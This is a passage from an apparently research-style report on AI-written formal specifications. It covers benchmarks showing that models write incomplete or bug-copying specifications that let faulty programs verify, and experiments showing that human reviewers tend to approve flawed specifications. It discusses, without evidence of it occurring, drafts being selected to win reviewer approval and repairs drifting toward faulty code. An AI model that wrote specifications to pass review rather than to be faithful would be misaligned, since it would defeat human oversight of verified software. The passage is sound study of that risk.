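The problems differ from one language to the next, so the table doesn't show that C itself causes the omissions. But C specifications often must state details that a casual description leaves out, such as which parts of memory a function may change and whether two pointers may point to the same memory.

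A Python problem shows how small an omission can be. The function should return x if a flag is true and y if it is false. The model's specification covered only the first case:

if the flag is true, the result is x.

A program that always returned x would pass verification. Like the sorting clause, the sentence is true but incomplete.

Some of the measured omissions may not be real. In one Rust problem about removing the last item of a list, the draft described the shortened list with a single equation and received credit for two of three conditions. A longer version that stated the new length and the unchanged items separately received full credit, though the two may well have meant the same thing. The scoring can also be too generous, because under the paper's formula a draft loses no credit for an extra precondition that excludes valid inputs, as long as its other clauses match the listed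 conditions.

The benchmark also bears on the earlier claim that weak specifications are easier to satisfy. When Qian and colleagues had models list the conditions in a requirement before formalising them, average coverage rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. The change was sharpest for Kimi in Rust, where coverage rose from 70% to 76% and the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. The fuller specifications probably required harder proofs, although needless complexity may have contributed to the drop. In two Rust problems involving multiplication, programs verified against the model's own specification but failed against the human-written one, which also required proof that the result would not overflow (grow too large for its type).

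Helping a model get more programs through verification does little to fix incomplete specifications. When DeepSeek could use the verifier's error messages to revise its C programs, the number that passed verification rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Most of the additional verified programs therefore had incomplete specifications. An organisation that tracked only how many programs passed verification would overestimate the improvement.

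### What people found when they read the specifications

The figures above all come from automatic scoring, but *A benchmark for vericoding* includes a small inspection by people. Some of its 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust) came from existing collections, and AI translated others from ordinary-language descriptions or from another formal language. The researchers read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source, at most about 125 in all. Roughly 9% of the inspected specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

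These faults had survived an earlier check, in which a model compared translated specifications with their originals. Some of the weak specifications came from the original human-written sources, so not all of the faults can be counted as AI errors. The sample also contained only problems that models had solved. Because weak specifications are easier to solve, the inspection may have overstated how common they were in the whole collection. The solved problems are still the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to trust a verified program.

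The faults varied by language. The researchers found no serious problems with the Dafny solutions, although models wrote trivial programs when a weak specification allowed them. In Verus, many specifications were missing part of the original task after translation. A program that meets such a specification satisfies the benchmark's rules but solves a different problem from the one originally set.

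### Obvious properties and subtle ones

Most of these benchmarks cover specifications of what a single function should return. Engineers also write specifications for whole designs, often to find out whether several computers can reach a bad state if they act in an unlucky order. TLA+ and Alloy are two languages for this purpose, and their tools search a design's possible states for one that breaks a stated property.

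Hillel Wayne, who teaches and consults on formal methods, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) that models tend to write obvious properties and miss subtle ones. His main example is an AI-written Alloy specification for a system that shares data about security threats. The specification defines an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned data or the data is signed. It then asserts that the system must refuse unsigned data when the policy forbids it, and that the system may accept signed data.

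Both assertions follow directly from the definition, so checking them can reveal little more than a mistake in the definition. The specification didn't compile, so presumably nobody had run it. One of its assertions is called "UnsignedImportMustBeDenied", which sounds like a security guarantee. A reader who relied on the names would think the specification protected the system against forged data, but it doesn't define how the system decides that data is signed.

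Wayne calls a property subtle if it can fail because of timing, chance or a chain of several events. He reports that even with explicit instructions, he and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness property, which states that something must eventually happen. He thinks this weakens predictions, including Kleppmann's, that AI will bring formal methods into ordinary programming, because making specifications easy to write doesn't help much if they check nothing of value.

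Wayne bases this claim on experience and did not measure it. He discusses one project in detail and says that he sees the same fault in almost every AI-written specification. As a counterexample, he cites Cheng Huang, an expert in the field, who used a model to write a property requiring that certain reads never return data older than the latest committed version. That property covers a whole history of events, and a mistake in handling simultaneous requests could violate it. Huang's system already had a full specification in another language, which may have helped, but Wayne also suspects that experts get more from the same models than beginners do. If so, the people who most need a model's draft are likely to get the weakest drafts. Wayne wrote in March 2026 and said that his article might be badly out of date by June.

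### From error rates to reviewers

In the formula from the invented example, all of these studies bear on b, the share of drafts that are unfaithful. None measures u, the rate at which people approve unfaithful drafts, because none asked people to approve or reject anything. The two rates can vary independently, since a model could write many weak specifications that any attentive reader would notice, or very few that almost nobody would. The researchers also did not train the models to win approval or select drafts that had won it, so ordinary mistakes, the prompts and the difficulty of the tasks explain the omissions better than persuasion does. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare approval rates for equally faulty specifications that a model has presented differently.

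It is also unclear how the rates carry over to large systems. The median length of Ye and colleagues' human-written specifications is four lines. If a model gets each clause right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a specification with 5 clauses is entirely right about 90% of the time, and one with 100 clauses about 13% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, and a team building a large system may take more care over its specification than a benchmark allows. But large systems also involve interactions between parts, which single-function tasks leave out.

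Unlike real projects, the textbook tasks also come with known answers. Qian and colleagues could count missing conditions because people had listed them in advance, and Post2Exe needs outputs that somebody has labelled right or wrong. A company that asks a model to specify a new payroll system usually has neither a complete list of conditions nor a full set of labelled cases. Producing them would be much of the work of writing the specification.

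## Specifications extracted from existing code

Specification mining derives a specification from existing code, its runs or its documents, so people don't have to write one from scratch. A company that wants a new payroll system, for example, usually has an old one to mine. People still have to decide which of the mined statements are true of the existing program and which describe what it should do.

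### How Daikon finds likely invariants

Daikon is a long-established mining tool. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues described its method in 1999, in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. It looks for invariants, which are properties that hold at a given point of a program on every run, and it works in five steps:

1. Add code to the program that records the values of its variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each function.
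2. Run the program on many test inputs.
3. Compare the recorded values with a list of candidate properties, such as "x is never 0", "x is less than y" or "the list is in order".
4. Drop a candidate as soon as one run violates it.
5. Report the survivors as likely invariants, leaving out any that could easily be coincidences.

Properties that hold at the start of a function serve as preconditions, and those that hold at the end serve as postconditions. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a version of Daikon that checks 75 kinds of property.

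Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, and somebody tests it on (2, 5), (1, 9) and (3, 4). The smaller number happens to come first each time. The table shows which candidate specifications are consistent with these tests, and how a fourth test, (7, 2), changes the list.

| Candidate | After three tests | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| x is less than y | kept | dropped |
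| The result equals y | kept | dropped |
| The result is at least x | kept | kept |
| The result is at least y | kept | kept |
| The result is either x or y | kept | kept |
| x is greater than 0 | kept | kept |

The property "the result equals y" is false for the function, but three tests were too few to show this. The property "x is greater than 0" remains in the extracted specification after four tests and will stay there until someone tests the function with a negative x.

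Daikon would not report most of these claims after so few runs, because it estimates how likely each pattern is to arise by chance. If x can take r different whole-number values, including 0, and all are equally likely, the chance that x is never 0 in v runs is (1 − 1/r)ᵛ. With r = 10 and v = 50 this is about 0.5%, so if x was never 0 in those 50 runs, Daikon reports the pattern at a threshold of 1%. This test filters out coincidences, but not patterns that come from how the tester chooses inputs. If the tester always puts the smaller number first, Daikon will still report "x is less than y" after a thousand runs.

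The 1999 experiments included a textbook program that adds up the numbers in an array. From 100 runs on random arrays, the tool recovered the textbook's postcondition, that the result equals the sum. It also reported that the array has between 7 and 13 elements, which was true only because the experimenters generated arrays of those lengths. With 100 arrays of more varied lengths, the precondition and postcondition it reported required only a length of at least 0.

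A false invariant can still be informative. For a Java class that implements a stack, Daikon reported that no item is null (Java's marker for "no object"). The class permits null items, but the tests never added one. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues think the report is worth showing to a programmer because it reveals a gap in the tests.

### When the program itself is wrong

Better tests remove accidental invariants from a mined specification, but not those caused by a bug. Suppose the programmer reverses a comparison, so that the function returns the smaller number. Daikon will report that the result is never greater than x or y, every further test will support this, and a verifier will prove it. Such a specification is misled, meaning that it copies a fault from the code it was written from. In the earlier notation, mining derives S from P, so P ⊆ S is almost guaranteed, but mining uses no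 information about I.

Nimmer and Ernst, in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, combined Daikon with ESC/Java, a checker that looks for errors in Java programs without running them. Across 11 programs, ESC/Java confirmed 530 of 554 mined invariants, or 96%. This shows close agreement with the code, but as Nimmer and Ernst point out, it doesn't measure agreement with what the programmer intended.

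A specification that repeats a bug in the code may help a reader who knows what the code was meant to do. Someone who wanted the larger of two numbers could easily overlook a reversed comparison sign, but would see at once that "The result is never greater than either input" is wrong. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses a similar idea to fix bugs. A model first describes the faulty code in ordinary language, including the defect. It then infers what the programmer probably intended, rewrites the description and produces a patch from it. If the patch fails a test, the model revises the description again, because the failure provides information about the intent that the faulty code does not contain.

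### Whether people can filter the results

In two experiments, people had to sort good invariants from bad ones, with seemingly opposite results. Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, gave 33 experienced programmers two small Java programs each. The programmers had to add annotations until ESC/Java could confirm that the program would never crash with a runtime error. Some started from Daikon's suggestions, others had a different assistant called Houdini, and others had no help.

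The researchers deliberately ran Daikon on poor tests. Between 17% and 63% of its suggestions were unverifiable, depending on the program and the tests. Even so, most users said that removing the wrong ones was easy, and the share of unverifiable annotations in Daikon users' final work was no larger than in other participants'. Nobody completed the hardest program. On the other two, 69% of attempts with either assistant succeeded, compared with 33% without one, though with so few participants the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.07). About a third of the Daikon users complained about the number of suggestions.

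Ten years later, in *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues directly measured how well people sort correct invariants from incorrect ones. Their 30 participants were 11 graduate students and 19 undergraduates at two Korean universities. Each received a printed Java class with between 84 and 127 invariants from Daikon, and marked each invariant as correct or incorrect. They had no checker and could not run the code. This table gives the average share of correct and incorrect invariants that participants misjudged.

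| Participants and class | Correct invariants rejected | Incorrect invariants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, stack | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| Graduates, matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduates, polynomial | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| Undergraduates, stack | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Undergraduates, matrix | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Undergraduates, polynomial | 31.7% | 45.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest figure for correct invariants, but its detailed results support the 31.7% in the abstract.)

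These figures measure something close to u, the false acceptance rate in the earlier formula. About 35% of the stack invariants were false, and keeping just those the undergraduates approved would have lowered that share only to about 30%. For the matrix class, the graduates' review would have cut the false share from 18% to about 7%.

Staats and colleagues looked for an explanation in the participants' grades and experience, the complexity of the programs and the length of the invariants, and found no strong relationship with any of them. Some of the hardest cases involved rare events. According to one false invariant, reading the top of the stack returns null exactly when the stack is empty. It looks right because the code returns null for an empty stack, but a program can also put null on the stack and read it back. The testers in the earlier Daikon example had overlooked the same possibility.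 A reader who makes the same assumption as the testers is poorly placed to notice what the tests missed.

The checker probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. ESC/Java took 5 to 15 seconds to run and flagged the annotations it could not confirm, so a user mostly had to decide whether to delete them. The Korean students had to find a counterexample in their heads, and the timetable allowed roughly 25 to 40 seconds per invariant. But the experiments also differed in their participants, materials and measures, and neither compared the same task with and without a checker.

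In Nimmer and Ernst's study, the tests for a program that groups items into sets happened to give every parent item a lower number than its children, which produced a false invariant. The textbook diagrams that participants received had the same pattern, and some participants believed the invariant and spent time trying to get it verified. The diagrams were persuasive in this report's sense, although nobody had meant them to be. Because the checker would not verify the invariant, the participants lost only time, but a reader with only the code and the diagrams might well have approved it.

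Neither experiment tested whether people can recognise a misled specification. Staats and colleagues told their participants to assume the program was correct, so they only had to compare each invariant with the code. A checker can do much of that comparison, but if the code has a bug, the checker's confirmation of a misled invariant may falsely reassure the reviewer.

### What models do with faulty code

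A language model can read both the requirement and the code, so in principle it can detect when they disagree. Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight bugs in a large collection of real Java bugs, including some that Daikon had missed. It remains an open question how often a model's specification follows the code when the code conflicts with the requirement.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with programming-contest problems. They gave three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) a requirement and a C program, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a formal specification language for C. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong answers by human contestants, but the models were not told this. These programs should fail verification against a faithful specification,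 because they don't meet the requirement.

To classify the specifications, the researchers turned each one into runtime checks, then ran the faulty program on up to 40 tests. These are the combined results for the three models on the faulty programs.

| Outcome | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not valid ACSL | 979 | 36% |
| Consistent with the requirement; verification fails | 676 | 25% |
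| Inconsistent with the requirement; verification fails | 368 | 14% |
| Unclassifiable; verification fails | 501 | 18% |
| Misled; the faulty program verifies | 111 | 4% |
| Weak; the faulty program verifies | 74 | 3% |

Only a quarter of the attempts produced a specification consistent with the requirement, and the three models were within two percentage points of one another. Most of the rest would not have given anyone false confidence, because the specification didn't compile or the program didn't verify. The unclassifiable specifications came mainly from GPT-5.5, and some may have been good but too complex for the method. The dangerous outcomes were the 185 specifications (7%) that let a faulty program through. Among these, misled specifications outnumbered weak ones by three to two.

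That ratio is less certain than the total. The automatic rule classifies a specification as weak if it accepts most of the runs in which the program is wrong and rejects few of those in which the program is right. A specification that copied the bug exactly would do the same, so the rule could misclassify it as weak. But people who labelled a sample of 150 specifications also found more misled (48) than weak (27).

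The rate also differed widely between easy and hard programs around the 7% average. For programs with no branches or loops, 28% of the specifications let the faulty program verify. With nested loops the figure was 0.5%, but even correct programs verified only about 1% of the time there. Some faults in the specifications therefore went unnoticed because the proofs failed. If proof tools improve and the specifications don't, more faulty programs could pass.

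A problem about counting cells shows why models rely on the code. A shape starts as one cell, and each further step adds every cell that shares a side with it, so the counts are 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program computed the count for step n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. The proof would have been just as easy if the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, because the postcondition would have copied the error. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the requirement did, and the verifier could not prove that the definition and the formula agree. The step-by-step definition is better evidence that the program is right, but it scored as a failure.

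Across all the correct programs, 23% of specifications verified when the models were given only the code, 18% with the code and the requirement, and 9% with the requirement and the function's inputs and outputs but not its body. Choosing a method by its verification rate therefore favors leaving out the requirement.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by having the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before they saw the code. That alone raised the number of consistent specifications only from 676 to 680. Up to three rounds of repair, guided by the verifier and a model acting as judge, raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5's total fell slightly with repair, from 256 to 251. Its specifications were best after one round and then got worse, possibly because further revisions moved them towards the faulty code.

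The researchers also compared their formal method with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons through the program in ordinary language and then judges whether it meets the requirement. HoarePrompt averaged 79% balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on correct and on faulty programs, while the best formal method averaged 27%. The formal method was scored more strictly, since it got credit for rejecting a faulty program only if the specification was also faithful. If scored only on whether programs verified, the basic formal method would get about 56% on the full benchmark, barely better than guessing.

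Contest problems have unusually detailed requirements, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

### When one model supplies both

A successful verification is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that correct programs pass more often than faulty ones. In Wang and colleagues' simplest group, 60% of the specifications for correct programs verified, compared with 28% for faulty programs. Someone who thought a program was equally likely to be correct or faulty should be about 68% confident that it is correct after it passes. If the model had copied every specification from the code, correct and faulty programs would pass equally often, and a pass would not be evidence of correctness.

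In that experiment, people wrote the programs and models wrote the specifications. When one model writes both, De Millo and colleagues' condition of independence fails even if the model never copies from one text to the other, because a single misreading of the request can end up in both. Agreement between the program and the specification is then evidence that the model was consistent, but a reviewer should look elsewhere for evidence that it understood the request.

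Adding tests from the same model may not help much. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which model-written tests tended to record what a program did rather than what it should do. A test that expects a program's faulty output passes and counts towards code coverage, so it raises common measures of test quality. A reviewer could then see a proof, a specification and a full set of passing tests that all rest on the same misreading.

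A loop invariant, which holds each time a loop repeats, can safely come from the code, because the verifier checks it and it isn't part of the final guarantee. The precondition and postcondition state that guarantee, so they need an independent source. A team could have a model draft them from the requirement alone, get them approved, and only then let the model see the code and add whatever the proof needs. This would stop later repairs from changing the postcondition to match a bug, although some correct programs might become harder to verify. It would not catch a misreading of the requirement in the approved draft, and if the same model then wrote the program, it would probably repeat the mistake.

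## Experiments on people reading formal specifications

To approve a draft responsibly, a person has to read the formal specification and work out what it permits. Researchers often assume people can do this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Three of the papers cited relevant evidence from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on people. Siu and colleagues then tested it themselves.

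### A formula about time

Temporal logic is a family of languages for stating how things may change over time. Roboticists use it to specify where a robot may go and when. Two of its operators are G ("globally"), which means always, and F ("finally"), which means at some point. In signal temporal logic (STL), each operator has a time interval.

Suppose a robot has 30 steps to reach a target on a grid, and loses if it comes within one square of a guard. This formula describes what it must do:

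G[0,30] (distance to guard > 1) ∧ F[0,30] (robot is at target)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula requires the robot to stay more than one square from the guard at every step from 0 to 30 and to be at the target on at least one of those steps. Every route that satisfies the formula wins.

If the first interval is changed to [0,20], the formula still rules out early contact with the guard, but it permits a robot to walk up to the guard at step 25 and reach the target at step 28. A reader who pictures the robot going straight to the target in 12 steps will see a win and may stop checking. To find the fault, the reader has to search for a losing route that the formula allows.

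### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory recruited 62 adult volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. They classed 13 of them as familiar with formal methods. After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

Each case paired a map for a simplified game of capture the flag with an STL specification that restricted the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

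- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it allows a plan that loses.

On average, the participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect about 50%.

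Participants tended to judge a specification valid whether or not it was, a pattern Siu and colleagues call affirmation bias. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82) and wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and both values are large by the usual convention. The researchers suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

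Because participants chose among three answers, the error rate on losing specifications is higher than the false acceptance rate. A participant who sensed that something was wrong with a losing specification, but thought no plan could satisfy it, was also marked incorrect, even though that person would not have approved the specification. The effect sizes don't show how much higher the error rate is.

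Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they were right. They were only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones (d = 0.09). The 13 who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. An organisation would therefore learn little by asking such reviewers which of their approvals needed a second look.

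Siu and colleagues expected the presentation to matter. They showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as decision trees and some as English text, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Participants tended to prefer the English, and several said it helped to have the symbols' meaning spelled out.

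The English version contained no symbols, so unfamiliar notation can't be the whole difficulty. A reader can understand every line of a specification and still not see which plans the lines together allow. But the English was a literal translation of the formula. A model's fluent explanation might help readers more or mislead them more, and this experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

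Low accuracy alone would be a problem, but it would not support the relocation argument, which depends on reviewers erring towards approval. The invented figures below compare two reviewers who are equally accurate when half of the drafts are unfaithful.

| | Balanced reviewer | Reviewer inclined to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful drafts approved | 65% | 90% |
| Unfaithful drafts approved | 35% | 60% |
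| Accuracy if 50% of drafts are unfaithful | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy if 15% of drafts are unfaithful | 65% | 82.5% |
| Unfaithful approvals per 1,000 drafts, if 15% are unfaithful | about 53 | 90 |

When most drafts are good, the second reviewer is right more often but also approves many more bad specifications. A team that measured only accuracy would prefer the second reviewer. It might rate a reviewer who approved everything higher still, since that reviewer would be right 85% of the time. Affirmation bias can therefore go unnoticed, or even look like skill, when most drafts are faithful.

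The bias also affects which faults a drafter can get past readers. If readers stop at the first plan that works, they will catch a specification that fails in ordinary cases but miss one that fails only in rare cases. Selecting the drafts that readers approve would then remove the obvious faults and keep the obscure ones. This is an inference from Siu and colleagues' explanation, which they did not test separately, and nobody in the experiment selected drafts this way.

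Other evidence for the bias is mixed. The students who classified mined invariants accepted false ones more often than they rejected true ones, in every class and in both groups. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed survey data in which people judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall, but in one round, when the sequence violated the formula, their correct answers did not significantly outnumber their wrong ones.

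### The follow-up with worked examples

Active learning is teaching in which students do something with the material instead of only listening or reading. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether active learning would help people judge specifications. The experiment used a game in which a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

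A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For some of them, a program checked each route against the specification and rejected any that broke it, while the rest got no feedback.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group averaged 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. The differences were not statistically significant, although the two groups that drew routes spent about twice as long on the task.

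That looks like a clear improvement on 45%, but the tasks were different.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from even guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols in each specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |

To compare the scores, suppose readers either know the answer or guess evenly among the options. Then a score of 45% with three options means they knew about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two options means they knew 30%. By the same calculation, the control group, whose task was closest to the earlier one, knew 24%. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, for example by spending less than a minute on each question, while the 2023 average covers everyone. However, the newer specifications were longer. Much of the 20-point difference could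 come from the design of the task, and the two experiments can't show how much, if any, reflects better reading.

The follow-up did not find affirmation bias again. Whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. One possible reason is that the follow-up offered only two answers, so people who spotted a fault could not be marked wrong for choosing the wrong kind of fault. The experiment was also much smaller, with at most 550 judgements compared with 1,860 in 2023, so it could have missed a moderate bias. Still, the most similar experiment available failed to find the effect, and the case for affirmation bias would be stronger if someone repeated the original design and found the bias again.

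The routes people drew help explain why the exercise achieved so little. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. People who called a specification valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it, whether or not it was valid. Those who wrongly called a specification valid had understood the constraints well enough to find winning routes, but had not found the losing one. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" seem to have relied on a losing route that the specification ruled out.

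Hurley and colleagues think that drawing routes may have led people to consider too few possibilities. One participant described a better approach of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, then checking whether it could still fail to reach the target in time. The researchers suggest training people to look for such cases or having software show them. Experiments with PICK, a tool that shows people concrete examples, follow a similar idea.

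### What people misread in short formulas

The Lincoln Laboratory participants had to understand a formula and then reason about everything it allowed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied only the first step, in a simpler language called linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL has no time intervals. It describes a sequence of states using the operators G and F, along with X for the next state and U for "until".

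The researchers began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed, although many knew some LTL. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, to find out which questions caused trouble. They then surveyed three more groups. The tasks included translating short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

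| Group | LTL into English | English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These results support having a model draft the specification and a person read it, since people made far fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. But researchers who knew the language still misread about one short formula in seven.

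Some misreadings make a specification seem weaker than it is. "Red U Green" means that the red light stays on until the green light comes on, and that the green light does come on. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, missed the second part. A reviewer with this misconception might reject a good specification or ask for an unnecessary clause.

Other misreadings make a specification seem stronger. One formula stated that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the state after that:

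G (Red ⇒ (X (not Red) ∧ X (X (Red))))

Eight answers said that the red light blinks forever. It does if it is on in the first or second state. But the formula also allows the light never to come on, because the formula requires something only when the light is on. A reader who wanted a blinking warning light could approve this specification and get a light that stayed dark.

A later talk, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, contains an error of the same kind. The task was to write a formula for "Red is on exactly once", and one wrong answer was:

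F (Red ∧ X (G (not Red)))

This formula means that the red light is on at some point and off from then on. It doesn't guarantee that the light comes on only once, because the light could have been on many times before. Every part of the formula belongs in a correct answer, but it lacks a condition that the light stays off beforehand, and nothing in it would prompt a reader to notice the omission. The talk draws on more than 3,000 responses over three years, and both students and people attending a specialist symposium made errors.

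### Trained readers of Z

The oldest experiments on people reading formal specifications used Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic. Psychologists knew that people make systematic errors when they reason about "if", "not" and "or" in ordinary language. In *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods* (1996), Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot set out to test whether the same errors occur in formal notation, where every connective has an exact definition. The results in *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) suggest that people's reasoning depends on features that should make no logical difference, such as whether a statement is about something familiar and whether its terms are negated.

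Siu and colleagues, summarising this work, report that computer scientists trained in Z still often relied on everyday reasoning shortcuts. One was matching bias, in which people treat a case as relevant because its description shares words with the rule. Given the rule "if the valve is open, the pump is off", someone with this bias would check the open valves and the stopped pumps, because both appear in the rule. They might overlook the running pumps, even though the rule is broken only when a pump runs while its valve is open.

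Participants also reasoned informally when a specification referred to real things. If a library specification included a borrower receiving a book but omitted the book leaving the shelf, a reader who knows how libraries work could supply the missing fact without noticing. Meaningful names usually make a specification easier to follow, but they may also lead readers to fill its gaps. Years of experience with formal methods best predicted accurate interpretation. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

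In *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014), 25 students at the University of Klagenfurt did better. They were in the last third of a course on Z, took the test without time pressure and chose their answers from a list. They got 89% right on the meaning of symbols, 79% on implications (statements of the form "if A, then B") and 63% on incomplete operations, which leave part of the outcome undefined.

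Students found nested implications harder, answering 83% correctly for a single implication and 66% for one inside another. They had particular difficulty with one of the incomplete operations, which added an item but had a precondition that did not cover every situation.

These figures are higher than those from Lincoln Laboratory, but the questions were narrower. The students worked out what a small specification did with given data, without having to decide whether every permitted outcome was acceptable. Their lowest score was on the task most like finding a weak specification, in which the reader has to notice what is left undefined. They were using Z at the time, which probably helped, and the results are good evidence that a few months of teaching can make the notation readable.

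### Ratings measure something else

Asking readers to rate a specification is easier than testing whether they can find its faults, and the results tend to be more encouraging. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that uses a model to write ACSL specifications for C programs. They showed 17 graduate students 14 functions, each with five specifications: one from SpecSyn, three from other AI-based tools, and a reference specification. The students had taken courses covering ACSL and didn't know where each specification came from. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured the intended behaviour.

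The table's last column gives recall, the paper's measure of a specification's strength. The recall figures come from a larger set of programs, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended behaviour | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| Reference | 3.99 | 3.95 | – |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |

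The students clearly marked down the two weakest tools, so their ratings were not arbitrary. But the ratings did not differ significantly between SpecSyn, SpecGen and the reference specifications, although SpecGen's measured recall was 16 points below SpecSyn's. The comparison is rough, because Ma and colleagues chose functions for which every tool had produced a specification, and SpecGen may have done better on those than it did overall.

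High ratings don't show that the students would have noticed a fault. A specification missing one of ten necessary clauses can be clear, helpful and mostly accurate, and deserve a 4, but still be unsafe to approve. The students also saw each specification next to the code, with no separate statement of what the program should do. They had to infer the intended behaviour from what the program did, so a specification that repeated a program's fault could have scored well. Measuring false acceptance would require giving students specifications with known faults and counting how many they approved.

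The capture-the-flag experiment measured both participants' opinions and their accuracy. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. If Siu and colleagues had asked only for opinions, they might have concluded that translating specifications into English made them easier to check.

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who reported that formal notations were hard to understand and that inconsistent specifications were hard to identify. Most still thought that formal methods could make systems safer. In a second study, 13 engineers who knew formal methods compared the raw output of a verification tool with an explanation that highlighted the inconsistent parts. Most said that the explanation helped them understand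 better and more quickly.

Engineers who find a notation difficult may ask for help or refuse to sign, which is safer than the misplaced confidence of the experts in the 2023 experiment. But the survey did not test whether engineers who found specifications hard were worse at judging them. The second study also relied on the engineers' own impressions, so it can't establish that the explanations reduced mistakes.

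### How far the results carry over

All of these samples are small, especially those of experts. The finding about overconfident experts depends on 13 people whose scores varied widely. Greenman and colleagues gave their 29 researchers only nine questions each, to limit how long the survey took.

Most of the Lincoln Laboratory participants had not seen STL before the experiment. A professional who reads Dafny every week would surely do better on Dafny than they did on STL. The tasks also differ, because a postcondition for a single function describes one input and one output, while a temporal formula describes a sequence of events, and the reader has to imagine many such sequences. The results are probably more relevant to specifications of robots, protocols and other systems that run over time than to the specification of a sorting routine. No experiment described here asked people to approve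 or reject Dafny or Lean specifications.

The experiments were also easier than real review in that participants knew exactly what counted as winning. A reviewer of a payroll system, for example, has to decide what people want as well as what the specification permits.

Participants had little to lose by making mistakes. In 2023 each correct answer earned 67 cents, with a $25 bonus for the best score, and wrong answers were not penalised. Siu and colleagues think the threat of losses could change people's behaviour. Reviewers who would be held responsible for an accident might search harder for faults. But they might also have a deadline and have seen good drafts from the same model, and both would make them more inclined to approve.

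The most serious limit of these experiments for the relocation argument is that nobody was trying to get a specification approved. The researchers chose the faults, and the specifications came without a persuasive explanation. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer cite a 1997 experiment in which comments influenced how well readers of Z specifications scored, so the text around a formula can affect comprehension. But none of these experiments tested whether a misleading comment would increase false acceptance.

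## Specification review in engineering practice

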